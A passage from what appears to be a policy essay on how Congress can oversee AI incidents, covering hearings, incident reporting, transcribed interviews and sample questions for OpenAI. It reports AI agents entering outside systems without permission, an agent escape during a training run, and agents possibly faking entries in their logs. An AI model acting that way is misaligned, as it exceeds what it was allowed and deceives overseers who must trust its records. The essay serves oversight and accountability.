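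Some of this may be changing for AI, because many companies and advocacy groups now follow the subject closely and a member who works on it can expect attention. But those companies and groups cannot judge what a member does in a closed briefing about Mythos, so Zegart's point about rewards still applies there.

Legislators sometimes meet in private when nothing requires it. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of them. They argue that the secrecy helped cause later bills to fail because the press and the public did not understand the proposals. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations and Congress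 has often failed to pass technology laws. Their complaint about the missing record is stronger, because nobody can now hold the executives to what they said.

### No one to take over afterwards

Even after a successful hearing, somebody has to check whether the company does what it promised. In the Microsoft case, the board that could have reviewed Smith's promises lost its members seven months later. CISA also has fewer people for such work. In a statement for the hearing on 4 June, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) said the agency had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025. They blamed the Trump administration and had a political reason to do so, but the loss would limit the agency whoever was responsible.

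American agencies also lack a general right to examine models. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. A regulator with its own powers could have demanded that information directly. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that the company replied to the senators by pointing to its own investigation and published report.

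In Australia, a government taskforce and a review were already under way when Kwon testified. The hearing probably contributed only a little to the planned regulator and reporting duty, but the taskforce and review could draw on the companies' support for mandatory reporting. In Britain, MPs heard from the companies and the government's testers, then recommended a regulator because no existing body had the powers they wanted.

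The lack of a regulator best explains the weak follow-up, but it does not explain why members learned so few new facts. Missing documents and poor preparation explain that better, and a committee can address both before Congress creates a regulator.

### From agencies to companies

Most research on oversight concerns government, and some of it applies to companies better than the rest. Park's findings are about how legislators behave, so they should apply whether the witness runs an agency or a company. Zegart's findings apply directly to the NSA but hardly at all to OpenAI.

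It is less clear that a hearing puts the same pressure on a company as on a president. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared more than 3,500 congressional investigative hearings between 1953 and 2006 with presidents' approval ratings. Twenty additional days of hearings in a month were associated with a fall in approval of about 2.5 percentage points. In their survey experiment, an accusation of misconduct damaged the president more when respondents read that it came from a congressional committee.

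An AI developer may suffer a similar loss of reputation, but it does not face elections. Customers who need its models may keep buying them, especially if its competitors have reported similar incidents. The hearings on AI incidents have also been brief, usually lasting a single day, and it would be extraordinary for one company to face twenty days of hearings in a month.

Congress also has less direct control over a company than over an agency. It can cut an agency's budget or obstruct its next nominee, but it usually needs a new law to change what a company does. But companies have weaker grounds than the executive branch for keeping information from Congress. The Legal 500's *Democrats Win Big* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, predicts that the incoming chairs will treat companies as a main source of information even when investigating the administration. A committee may therefore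 find it easier to learn what OpenAI told CISA from OpenAI than from CISA.

According to the same advice, transcribed interviews will become more common. In these, staff question a witness in private and a reporter takes down every word. The interviews are voluntary, though a false answer can lead to a referral to the Justice Department. For an incident like the Hugging Face one, staff could spend hours with the engineer who handled the July alarm before members questioned Altman in public. The committee would need to publish all or most of the transcript to avoid repeating the mistake of the 2023 forums.

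### What hearings do well

A public record is useful long after the hearing. The House printed Smith's testimony, so anyone can compare his promises with what Microsoft later did. Kwon's promise to notify victims immediately is also on record.

Preparing for a hearing also makes a company decide its position. In Sydney, Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also admitted the company had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary disclosure, and thought a law would set "clear expectations". OpenAI may have reached these views in September, when the breach became public, but the hearing gave it a deadline for stating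 them.

Even the prospect of a hearing can affect companies. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* advises them to list their AI incidents now, record how they detected and handled each one, and make sure their public statements match their internal records. Lawyers naturally stress legal preparation, but a company that follows this advice will know more about its own incidents, and a committee will be able to request a more useful document.

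Hearings also give insiders a place to speak. In New York, after company representatives gave evasive answers, the council heard from former employees Jacob Coxon (Anthropic and OpenAI), Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI). Coxon called the industry's approach "extremely reckless". All three had already left their companies, and Coxon had made his criticism public in September, so the hearing mainly gave existing critics a larger audience.

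Current employees take a greater risk. Federal law makes it a crime to threaten witnesses to influence their testimony to Congress, but protection from dismissal is less consistent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell Congress about suspected securities fraud, but an engineer worried about an AI agent's internet access might not be describing fraud. A committee can reduce the risk by interviewing employees privately and asking the company for the documents they describe, so that the evidence doesn't depend on naming anyone.

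Hearings can also prepare the way for legislation, although their influence is hard to trace. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. There is no evidence that she took the idea from Paul Ohm's Senate testimony on liability, but senators who heard him will understand why someone might want such a law.

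### Rewriting a question about safety

At a Senate hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Maria Cantwell asked Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy expert at Vanderbilt University, what was needed "to make sure that we get this right". Ramzanali recommended protecting critical infrastructure better, testing models before release and looking at the supply chain behind each threat, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. This is a good way to ask an independent expert for advice, but a company executive could answer the same question with a list of the company's principles.

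Suppose a senator plans to ask OpenAI, "Are you confident that your agents are safe?" The witness can say that safety is a priority and that the company is always improving. Both statements may be true, and the senator has learned nothing. A better version would be:

"Since 1 November 2025, how many times has one of your agents entered, or tried to enter, an outside system without the owner's permission? For each case, when did it happen, when did a person or a monitoring system at OpenAI first flag it, and when did you tell the owner and any government agency? What share of your agents' runs from that period have you searched, and how did you choose which runs to search?"

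The start date matches the period that OpenAI says it is already reviewing. The question also avoids the word "breach", which OpenAI did not accept for its agents' activity on federal websites, and the word "incident", which people count in different ways. In October, two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's complaint refers to more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, 27 of which the company had reported. These figures could all be accurate if the sources counted different things.

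The dates in the first two rows below come from the Medicare case and are in Australian time (the break-in was on 18 June in the United States). The other answers are invented.

| Information requested | Possible answer | What the committee could do next |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened, and when OpenAI first flagged it | 19 June and 12 August | Ask which monitoring was running during the test, and why it missed the break-in for up to eight weeks |
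| When OpenAI told the owner | 10 September | Request the internal messages from the 29 days in between, and use the delay to judge what deadline a law should set |
| Which agencies OpenAI told | None | Ask CISA whether an earlier warning would have helped other victims, and consider requiring one |
| How much of the logs OpenAI has searched | 40 percent, starting with the riskiest tests | Get a date for the rest, and ask for an independent check of a random sample |
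| Any of the above | "I don't know" | Set a deadline for a written answer, then subpoena the few records that would contain it |

The number of break-ins means little unless we also know what share of its runs OpenAI searched. If it searched 40 percent of them and found 80 cases, a simple projection would give 200 in total. The true number is probably lower if OpenAI searched the riskiest tests first, and it could be higher if the search tool misses some cases.

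A random sample can put an upper limit on how many break-ins the company has missed. Say OpenAI considers a million runs clean, and an independent reader checks a random 1,000 of them and finds no break-ins. If more than about 0.3 percent of the million runs contained a break-in, a sample of that size would include at least one about 95 percent of the time, so the committee could be fairly confident that the company had missed no more than about 3,000. If the reader checked 10,000 runs and still found none, the limit would fall to about 300. This assumes that the reader can recognise a break-in, which may be difficult if agents have faked entries in their logs.

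The committee should send the question a couple of weeks before the hearing so that the witness can't reasonably claim to need more time. OpenAI could supply the full list in writing, and the executive could give the totals in under a minute, leaving the senator about four minutes to ask about the longest delay.

### Congress in December 2026

Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Hassan has said one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and safety. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) links her plan to the covert chatbot tests. Those tests concern misuse by members of the public, so agents that break into companies may get less attention. Other committees will also want to investigate AI. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, has said she will focus on "responsible regulations for AI".

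The chip company Nvidia may take up much of lawmakers' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology investigations they plan. Most of the entries from late November concern Nvidia, particularly its compliance with export controls. Those questions are worth answering, but an inquiry into Nvidia's exports would reveal little about OpenAI's agents.

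House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. If OpenAI had done this for the Medicare breach, Congress would have heard by about 14 August, almost four weeks before Services Australia did. But companies can ignore the request, and it does not cover notifying victims. The deadline also depends on what a company counts as detection, so committee staff should ask each company to define that before the first incident.

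Senators have not agreed on who should lead the work. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen supports the idea. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". A single committee could build expertise and call a company once instead of five times, but creating it would require votes from existing committee chairs, who would lose power to it.

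The proposals differ widely. Cantwell, who is likely to take over from Cruz, has published a framework that includes enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. The reporting duty would address the delay in the Medicare case. Unless they also covered internal use, the audits would have been less useful at Hugging Face, where an unreleased research model ran most of the attacking agents.

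Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue developers and would leave state law in place. It would help only victims who found out that an agent had harmed them and wanted to go to court. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems in an emergency. A switch would also need rules about when to use it. In September, OpenAI took two hours to intervene in a training run after detecting an escape. Bernie Sanders would go furthest and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

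On 4 December, there was still no clear agreement on which ideas could become law, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Members had also not decided whether federal rules should override state ones. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes. The National Law Review therefore considers oversight and narrow measures more likely than a comprehensive law, although it suggests a bill could pass as part of the annual defence authorisation. It sees better prospects for bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

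Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had made a federal deal more likely than a year earlier. Cruz also said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Incident reporting looks like one of the easier places to start, because OpenAI has publicly asked for national rules that include it. The debate would probably then be about the deadline and threshold for reporting, and whether companies must also tell victims.

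Cantwell has also worked with a Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. On 13 October they wrote to Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Task Force, and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says they wanted a national response based on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They asked for CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the national laboratories to have enough money and technical expertise to test advanced models independently.

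Their second letter, dated 17 November and released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), was more specific. The senators cite serious vulnerabilities that AI had found in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. They also say American banks had found AI agents accessing customers' accounts and in some cases could not tell whether the customer had sent them. They ask Clayton to bring developers, security companies and agencies together to use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities, while setting security standards for the agents that do this work. They also propose a national "grand challenge" to cut the time between discovering a critical vulnerability and protecting systems from it.

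This would help an organisation like Services Australia, which had a vulnerable server and was slow to act on a warning. It would do less about OpenAI's delay in sending that warning, because the November letter contains no proposal to make developers report what their agents have done. The plan requested of Clayton in the letter would assign responsibilities to agencies, set measurable milestones and identify the money and legal powers needed. His recommendations are due around the start of February. By then Cantwell will probably chair the Commerce Committee and could invite him to explain which of the two senators' proposals he had accepted.
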